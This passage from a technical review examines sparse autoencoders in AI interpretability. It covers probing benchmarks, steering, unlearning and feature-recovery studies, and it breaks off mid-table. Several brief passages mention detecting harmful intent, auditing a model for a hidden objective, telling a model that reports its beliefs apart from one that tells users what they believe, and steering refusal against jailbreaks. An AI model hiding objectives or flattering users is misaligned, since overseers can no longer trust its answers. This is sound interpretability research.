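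A small example supports Marks's point. Suppose a model represents requests about poison as (1, 1, 0, 0), fraud as (1, 0, 1, 0), stalking as (1, 0, 0, 1), and harmless requests as (0, 0, 0, 0). A perfect SAE has one latent for each harmful topic. The probe's training data includes poison and fraud but no stalking. A probe on the latents therefore puts weight on the poison and fraud latents but none on the stalking latent, which is never active in training. It gives a request about stalking a score of 0, the same as a harmless one.

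A linear probe on the raw activations can do better. Of the weights that give both poison and fraud a score of 1, those with the smallest sum of squares are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. With these weights, a request about stalking scores 2/3, which puts it above every harmless request. The probe partly uses the first entry, which all the harmful topics share, while the SAE's dictionary represents the topics separately. Nobody has shown that this happened in Gemma, but the example shows that a sparse probe can do worse on new data even if the SAE has no flaw.

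Marks also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a classifier may use. In the Google DeepMind experiment, an automatic procedure selected the latents, so their readability played no part in the main comparison. Readability did help when the researchers noticed the question-mark latent.

Nanda replied that the probing result was only one of many reasons for the change. Several other attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed. Researchers had also found more flaws in SAEs, including features they missed and latents that often failed to activate when the concept they supposedly represented was present. The few successes either seemed contrived or involved discovering something new. Nanda admitted that it was awkward to explain this overall judgement in the same post as one of the experiments behind it.

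The team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. Nanda thought it still counted against SAEs, because if their justification is usefulness, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but considered the size of the gap a sign that they had failed to find the right concepts. The constructed example above weakens that inference, since a gap can also appear when the concepts are right. The practical complaint remains, because a company choosing a detector has no reason to care why one works better.

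Marks accepted much of Nanda's evidence but thought that some of it applied to more than SAEs. Poor reconstructions and unclear latents are flaws specific to SAEs. But when a simple method unrelated to interpretability beats SAEs at a task, Marks thought people should conclude that interpretability in general is less necessary than they had believed. Marks counted linear probes among these methods when researchers use them only as classifiers and ignore the directions they find.

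Marks gave three examples of simple methods that had made earlier SAE results look less impressive:

- In an auditing exercise, where researchers try to discover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning had proved a good alternative to SAEs.
- Linear probes had also managed to find spurious correlations in datasets.
- Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from short biographies. Simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

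The success of these methods counts against interpretability to different degrees. Searching the data doesn't involve looking inside the model. Using a linear probe to find flaws in a dataset is arguably interpretability, so its success mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

If Google DeepMind's results mainly reveal flaws in SAEs, moving researchers to other interpretability methods should help. If they show that simple methods outside interpretability are often enough, that move may achieve little, and the better alternative may lie outside the field. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the experiment, drew both conclusions. Conmy had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had done little mechanistic interpretability work since the first experiments, but also thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

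Later in the discussion, Marks conceded that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards listing everything in a model in order to make it safe, and that it was reasonable for them to feel that SAEs had fallen short. This is one researcher's impression and not a survey, but it supports the view that the strong version of the superposition story shaped expectations.

Marks had never relied on that plan, and considered SAEs an elaborate way of grouping activations that was loosely connected to how the model worked. Marks thought interpretability was mostly valuable for overseeing a model when no data could isolate the behaviour of interest. For example, it might be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer its user believes. The work on biographies was a simple example, because it removed the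 classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could instead put that effort into collecting better data.

### What the team has released since

The team continued to produce SAEs after the decision. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says that, to the company's knowledge, this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

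The release of Gemma Scope 2 was consistent with the team's earlier decision, which cut back research into SAEs themselves but not their use. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is a lower priority and expresses the hope that the release will be useful to others. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) said they built it because of a surge of recent work with SAEs. They were interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and to study how large models carry out multi-step computations, but were "less excited" about new SAE designs. They also listed finding practical tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem.

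Gemma Scope 2 also used some of the March 2025 work. The team trained SAEs on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on the chat models' own replies, much as it had for the probing experiment. It also adopted a version of a training penalty from the March notes that discourages very frequently active latents, which tend to be hard to interpret.

A penalty on L0 doesn't prevent such latents, because it depends only on the average number of active latents. Two latents each active on 10% of tokens add 0.2 to L0, and so do two active on 19% and 1%. The new penalty includes the squares of these frequencies, which add up to 0.02 in the even case and about 0.036 in the uneven one, so training now favours the even case. With a strong version of the penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

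The March notes had also described a problem with the usual way of scoring interpretability, which is to average over all the latents. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 9,900 each respond to one particular pair of words and are easy to explain, while the other 100 are active on every token and make no sense. The SAE's average score is 99%. But if one word-pair latent is also active on a typical token, only one of the 101 active latents is interpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. The usual average could have led the field to think its SAEs were more interpretable than they were in practice.

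Members of the team have supported SAEs in other ways. Nanda helped write a public introduction, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Smith and Nanda supervised a project that used SAEs to analyse collections of text, which is close to the use that had worked best in their own experiment. But the Gemma 4 SAEs that Neuronpedia (2026) lists came from Decode Research, not Google DeepMind, and were released in May 2026.

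## Other comparisons with simple methods on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's test covered one concept, harmful intent, in one model. Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods for classifying text, steering models, removing knowledge and preventing unwanted output. SAEs did worse in most of these comparisons, though how much worse often depended on how much care the researchers had put into the SAE and the baseline.

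### Probing on 113 datasets

The broadest test of probing comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page.

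The team ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the last token's activations at layer 20. To build an SAE probe, they fed these activations to a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, to those latents. The baselines used the raw activations. They were ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

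Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to lose when data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. They thought SAEs might help when the data was poor, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts has less to learn. They therefore created four difficult conditions:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples;
- class imbalance, with between 5% and 95% of the examples positive;
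- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- covariate shift, with test texts of a different kind from the training texts, such as translations.

An SAE probe that is worse on average could still be useful if people could tell in advance which datasets it suited. The team tested this by imagining a practitioner who picks whichever of the five baselines does best on validation data, then uses it on new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's results.

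Choosing on validation data guards against the common mistake of picking winners by test score. If five SAE probes and one baseline are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, an SAE probe will have the highest test score five times out of six, and anyone going by test scores would wrongly conclude that SAEs usually win.

With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any level of data scarcity or imbalance. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data doesn't represent the test data well, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

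The team traced one failure to a single latent. The task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and a latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all. Its description was accurate for English text but broader than the concept the latent had captured.

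Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Little of the progress in reconstruction during that period seems to have carried over to probing.

### Gains that vanished against better baselines

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that throughout the project they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, looked hard for a stronger baseline, and saw the advantage disappear. They found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

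The clearest case involved combining information from a whole text. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They took each latent's highest value over all the tokens, and did the same with each entry of the raw activations for the baseline. This put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a latent's maximum shows how strongly its concept appears anywhere in the text, while a single entry of the residual stream has no particular meaning.

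For example, suppose that a model represents a concept as the first entry of its activations minus the second, and that a text has two tokens with activations (3, 3) and (2, 0). The concept is absent from the first token and has strength 2 in the second. Taking the maximum of each entry across the tokens gives (3, 3), where the concept has strength 0.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that learns which tokens to read:

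```
weight of token t:  a_t = softmax over tokens of (x_t · q)
score of the text:  sum over tokens of a_t (x_t · v)
```

Here x_t holds the activations of token t, and softmax turns the values into positive weights that sum to 1. Training adjusts q, which sets each token's weight, and v, which determines what the probe reads from the token.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Pooling the latents over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines in that comparison still used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell by more than half, to 8.7%, which was still higher than without pooling.

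SAEs kept a modest advantage in one investigation of faulty data. A latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, and often seemed to be right. The team had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original for a quarter of them. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the latent agreed with the models considerably more often on the sentences where they contradicted the original labels. A plausible reason is that the SAE was not trained on the faulty labels. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

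Some researchers still report that SAEs make better classifiers. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat probes on hidden states, which conflicts with the results of Kantamneni's team. Those probes read only the last token, so a weak baseline may account for part of the advantage. But both teams experimented with pooling, and they also used different data and classifiers and chose latents differently. Lamsiyah and colleagues examined the conflict and concluded that only an experiment that matches everything else could show whether baselines explain the whole disagreement.

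Their survey also includes a warning about small changes in set-up. Li and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study how Gemma 2 2B judges sentiment. The gain in F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another.

The interpretability company Goodfire reported a commercial success in using SAE probes to detect personal data for the Japanese firm Rakuten. Probes trained on synthetic text outperformed other methods on real data, and also did better with noisy labels and in languages other than English. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no overall benefit under similar conditions. Goodfire has an interest in the method and its result concerns one task, and SAE probes also had isolated wins among the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues tested. But Goodfire's result carries more weight than most of those wins because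 companies do need to train on synthetic data and then work on real data.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a wider range of methods on concept detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one supposedly had its own latent.

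For each concept, a larger language model wrote texts that contained it, and the team paired these texts with others that did not. Most methods could learn from 144 such examples. The detection test also included harder cases, where a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. For example, a fluent answer about baseball that ignored the instruction would score 0 overall, even if it got 2 for both concept use and fluency.

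| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by the AxBench team | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
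| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly at detection mainly because of the descriptions. When the team used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. But an SAE that needs labelled examples loses one of its main attractions. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the detection test may reveal little about which methods capture meaning.

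The steering results are worse for SAEs, but they don't repeat the pattern from probing. SAEs beat linear probes, which were among the worst methods tested. The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for producing it. The difference between average activations, which takes only a few lines of code to compute, did better than SAEs, though it won only 59% of head-to-head comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

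Prompting performed far better than both. It is a natural way to make a model talk about baseball, but the comparison favours it because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Steering would be more valuable where instructions fail.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs scored poorly partly because the automatic descriptions tended to name specific words and miss more abstract concepts. Several replies have started from this weakness.

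### Choosing better latents

A latent that is active on text about a topic won't necessarily make a model write about that topic when amplified. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov gave each latent an output score, which measures whether amplifying it promotes the words one would expect. Dropping latents with low scores improved steering more than dropping the same number at random. Selecting latents by what activates them, as the AxBench team did with its training examples, may therefore miss the ones that are useful for steering.

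In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for latents whose activity on the posts matched a tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

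This is good evidence that AxBench understated what SAEs can do. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that SAEs beat simple baselines. The LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts, and prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler tags, so LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the most promising pairs of latents and tags, whereas the methods in AxBench had to handle whichever concepts the AxBench team had sampled. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't discard it just because the SAE has no good latent for it.

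Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering with latents for products. They describe it as a form of controlled damage to the model that is more useful for checking what a latent does.

Other researchers are still working on how to select latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. An SAE often splits a concept among several similar latents, so adding some of those that were not picked may help. The paper looks for them by comparing latents with the direction of a probe, so its SAE method also uses the simple one.

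Results from another benchmark suggest that careful selection doesn't always make SAEs competitive with simpler methods. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same calculation on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods' best settings used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

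*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that steering a model by amplifying latents linked to refusal made it more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at a range of ordinary tasks, even on safe inputs.

### Removing knowledge and regular expressions

Side effects are harder to avoid in unlearning, because the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge while leaving related harmless knowledge intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to suppress knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the values of related latents. Kantamneni and colleagues describe this method as less effective than the baselines.

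Later methods try to intervene more selectively. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends conditional clamping. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another method that uses a classifier to decide when to intervene, and others that change the model's weights. They warn against crediting the SAE with every improvement, since a better rule for when to intervene could help other methods too. The studies also differ in the knowledge they target and in how they test whether a model can relearn it, so their results don't yet provide a ranking of the methods.

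The best-known success for SAEs involved a software company that wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose bugs, without using regular expressions. The company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used SAE latents to detect when the model was writing a regular expression and steer it away.

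Marks said this would, if true, be the first known use of SAEs on a problem researchers had not invented themselves. The comparison included directions from supervised probes, so the baselines were reasonably strong. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning no competing method did better on one goal without doing worse on another. Kantamneni and colleagues note that labelled data was scarce in this comparison, a setting where one would expect an SAE to help.

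Smith and colleagues classed it among the niche successes. Regular expressions look distinctive, and few people need a model to avoid writing them, so success here is a poor guide to whether SAEs can detect deception or harmful intent. The narrow need doesn't weaken the evidence, though. The study began with a user who had a problem and had already tried the obvious solutions, which few other SAE studies did.

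### New combinations of concepts

Linear probes also have limits, including one that superposition predicts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a classifier performs on new combinations of familiar concepts.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions as an equilateral triangle, with "French" at (1, 0), "question" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "dog" at (−0.5, −0.87). The training data for a French detector contains French questions, at (0.5, 0.87), and English questions about dogs, at (−1, 0). A linear probe with weights (1.5, 0.87) and no offset separates them perfectly, with scores of about 1.5 and −1.5. But a French statement about a dog, at (0.5, −0.87), scores about 0, so the probe can't classify it, because its weights count "dog" as evidence against "French". A method that is given the three directions and searches for a sparse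 explanation would find "French" and "dog".

In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on such tests, although the reasoning above implies that they should. The researchers created artificial data with known features and held back certain combinations for testing. A classical algorithm that searches for a sparse explanation of each input was about 97% accurate on the new combinations when it was given the true directions.

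The team then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with the classical algorithm. This barely helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Learning the dictionary with a classical method worked better when there were few features. With 500 or fewer features, that method reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With 10,000, it also failed to learn a good dictionary and fell behind.

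Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the failures of SAEs don't refute superposition. Their experiments support this, since a better dictionary could recover superposed features from the same artificial data. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, however, SAE latents had a lower average accuracy (94.6%) than linear probes (95.6%) and the classical method (95.8%). None of these datasets held out known combinations of concepts, so the predicted weakness of linear probes remains untested on natural text.

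### How reliable the benchmarks are

To improve SAE dictionaries, researchers need to be able to tell which ones are better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection, and recommended abandoning two.

One of the two, spurious correlation removal, begins with a probe trained on misleading data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much deleting the latents linked to gender reduces the bias. Chanin ran a version of the test on artificial data with known features, and a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, the scores of some SAEs fell as their training progressed.

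The other tests had trouble detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. On several measures, the best variant was different for each starting point. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. SAE improvements reported from a single training run may often be due to chance.

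This does little to undermine the negative results on probing. The most reliable test in the audit was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and its scores varied by only about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE. However, the scores can level off while SAEs still have room to improve. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE could detect single features with more than 99% accuracy using 16 latents, although the match between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A much better SAE might therefore have scored about the same, which could partly explain why newer designs seemed to bring so little improvement.

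### Should wins have been easier to find?

Google DeepMind's team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses would be easier to find. The strength of this argument depends on how often a useful tool would win the tests that people ran.

Suppose a useless tool would win 5% of comparisons by luck, a useful one would win 30%, and SAEs win one out of ten. That result is about 2.6 times as likely if SAEs are useless as if they are useful. But if the tests suit SAEs so badly that even a useful tool would win only 10% of them, the same result is slightly more likely if SAEs are useful. These percentages are invented, but people who disagree about the argument largely disagree about how often a useful tool would win these comparisons.

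These tests may have understated how useful SAEs are. Most of them supplied labelled examples of a known concept, which is what supervised methods were designed for. One reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose, because some tasks need many features and others need features that the model doesn't represent at the chosen layer. A linear probe can combine many weak clues, whereas an SAE probe has a limited number of latents. Another commenter accepted that using one layer for everything favoured the baselines, but doubted that it made much difference.

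People also started drawing conclusions when researchers had made few serious attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues could list only three cases in which SAEs had helped with one, each a detailed study of a single example, and two negative results. That was too few to show that serious attempts rarely succeed.

Publication bias could distort the record in either direction. Researchers who hope a method works have little reason to strengthen a baseline that is already losing. Kantamneni and Engels nearly reported several gains that later vanished, one of them after a check that Nanda suggested. Negative results can also come from putting too little effort into the SAE method. AxBench's headline detection score for SAEs relied on descriptions that its own team considered poor, and a simple change to the selection removed most of the deficit. After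 Google DeepMind's announcement, a paper showing that SAEs failed also had interested readers, though nobody has measured whether this affected what people published.

Defenders can also argue that current SAEs are immature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that SAEs trained on general text spread a limited number of latents over too many subjects, and reports better results from training on medical text alone. The artificial-data experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues also leave open the possibility of a much better dictionary. But Google DeepMind's team had closed only about half of the gap it found by training on more relevant text, and more than a year of new SAE designs had hardly changed the probing scores. Defenders who make this argument have a reason to expect more from future SAEs, but they are also accepting that the existing ones fell short.

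SAEs have rarely beaten simple methods on these tasks. This is fairly strong evidence against the hope that they would broadly improve work on known concepts, and it has become stronger as more people have looked for exceptions. In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues still advised starting with a well-tuned probe to predict a known target, and trying directions in the raw activations before using an SAE to control a model's output.

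## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the features the theory predicts

An SAE can lose to a linear probe even if it has found the model's features, as the perfect dictionary did in the example of poison, fraud and stalking. An SAE can also be useful without finding the model's features. The question-mark latent helped Google DeepMind's team clean its data, and would have done so whether or not the model treats question marks as a separate unit. Recovery matters most for the plan to list everything a model represents, because a list of the wrong units could leave out a dangerous feature.

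### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, a broad latent often breaks up into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a fairly harmless case in which a Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens beginning with a capital L and another for those beginning with a small l. Researchers can use the two together to detect tokens that start with either form of the letter.

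Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog, so that a dog is (1, 1). Ideally, the SAE would have one latent for each direction, and both would be active on "dog". But, as with the red circle, a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions has a lower sparsity penalty, about 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The dog latent therefore comes to represent "animal" as well, and the animal latent is inactive on dogs. The encoder can do this with weights of 1 and −1, which give the animal latent a value of 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty.

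Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced this effect in an SAE with four latents, trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, as "dog" does with "animal", the latent for the broader feature stopped responding when both were present. The four feature directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, so the sparsity penalty was enough to cause the error without any superposition.

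They found a similar case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens beginning with S, but it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, deleting the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

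Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their tests used first letters, which are an unusual kind of concept but make errors easy to check. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. The texts that most strongly activate a deception latent might all be deceptive, but a person reading them couldn't tell that the latent had failed to activate on other deceptive texts.

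### Dictionaries that disagree

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others could replace latents it already had. They also trained SAEs on the dictionaries of other SAEs and found that many latents broke down into parts. Chanin and colleagues cite an example of this method in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

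The random weights an SAE starts training from also affect which features it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The paper recommends treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break down activations, rather than as a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

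Two dictionaries can have no matching features even if both describe the same space perfectly. Suppose one SAE learns three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Positive amounts of these can add up to any point in the plane. A second SAE might learn the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, which would do so equally well. The closest pairs would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. Studies that compare dictionaries usually require at least 0.7 for a match, so by that standard these two would have no features in common.

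*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different starting weights. A latent had a 75% chance, on average, of reappearing in another run, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The dictionaries were an eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's and the model was different, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The individual latents changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space.

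Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, have stronger evidence that SAEs converge on many of the same directions. They proved that if a model builds its representations from sparse features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

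Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. This happened with a latent for words beginning with "a", which became less accurate as the dictionary grew and then recovered. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so the splitting may have come from limiting active latents too strictly.

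These results answer part of Leask and colleagues' criticism, but they come from embedding models and may not hold for models that generate text. The proof also guarantees less than the experiments showed. For example, if a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the dictionary must be four times as large for the proof to cover twice as many features.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces some of the instability to a few enormous activation values that many language models produce at certain tokens. Because of these values, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations.

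Suppose a feature's direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (60, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) could reconstruct the activation with a strength of 60. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could also reconstruct it, each with a strength of 50, because their second entries cancel. A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are. If the limit leaves room for both latents, training doesn't favor the single latent, and different runs can learn different combinations. If a researcher deletes one of the pair to measure its importance, the reconstruction becomes (30, −40) or (30, 40), which could badly disrupt the model. The deleted latent would then look very important, even though another run might not have learned its direction.

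In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The dominant direction also inflated the usual reconstruction score. In Qwen 2.5 7B, everything outside that direction made up only about 0.11% of the variance, so the SAEs scored 99.96% even though they failed to explain a third of this remainder.

Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty had a similar effect in GPT-2, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs with this penalty were more stable. But even after the correction, only 44–68% of latents across the whole dictionary recurred.

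The problem is also unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's negative result. That team used a version of Gemma 2 9B, and Delisle and Tan found that about 90% of the top 50 latents for Gemma 2 9B recurred without any correction.

### Circles and unexplained error

The circles that Engels and colleagues found are a problem even for a dictionary that never changes. An SAE might represent the circle of days of the week with seven latents, one for each day, and a person could label them all correctly. But the labels wouldn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, and the models rely on that order for modular addition.

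Engels and colleagues also reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean late on Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) casts doubt on this. In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a clock time moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activations along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The weekdays behaved more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven latents might therefore capture the states, though still not their arrangement.

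SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear rule could predict about half of this error from the original activation. Some errors are naturally predictable in this way. For example, if an SAE shrinks everything by 2%, the error is always 2% of the activation.

The small SAE with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) shows how other errors can arise. It reconstructs (1, 0) and (0, 1) perfectly, so a linear rule that predicts the error correctly for both must predict zero error for every activation. But when the first and third features were present together, the activation was (1.8, −1.6) and the error was (0.12, −1.44). A linear rule can't express this error because it depends on which features occur together.

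Engels, Smith and Tegmark also found that larger SAEs reconstructed mostly the same passages poorly as smaller ones did, so a larger dictionary may not be enough to eliminate the error. The remaining error could contain features the SAEs missed or structure that sparse directions can't describe.

### Artificial data with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested recovery directly on artificial data. The data combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the data.

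When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, the features ranged in frequency from one input in 16 to about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. They found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

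TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the activations contained enough information to recover them, and the other designs failed in that case because of their training. The artificial data may also have been unusually crowded. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the team's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160, had one active latent for every 14. But the artificial features were independent, and the correlations in real text would probably make recovery harder. TopK also came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with more realistic correlations.

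### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an SAE could score on a real model when they kept much of it from learning. They froze the decoder's directions at random values in one baseline and the encoder's weights at random values in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table compares these baselines with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

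| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | Editing score |
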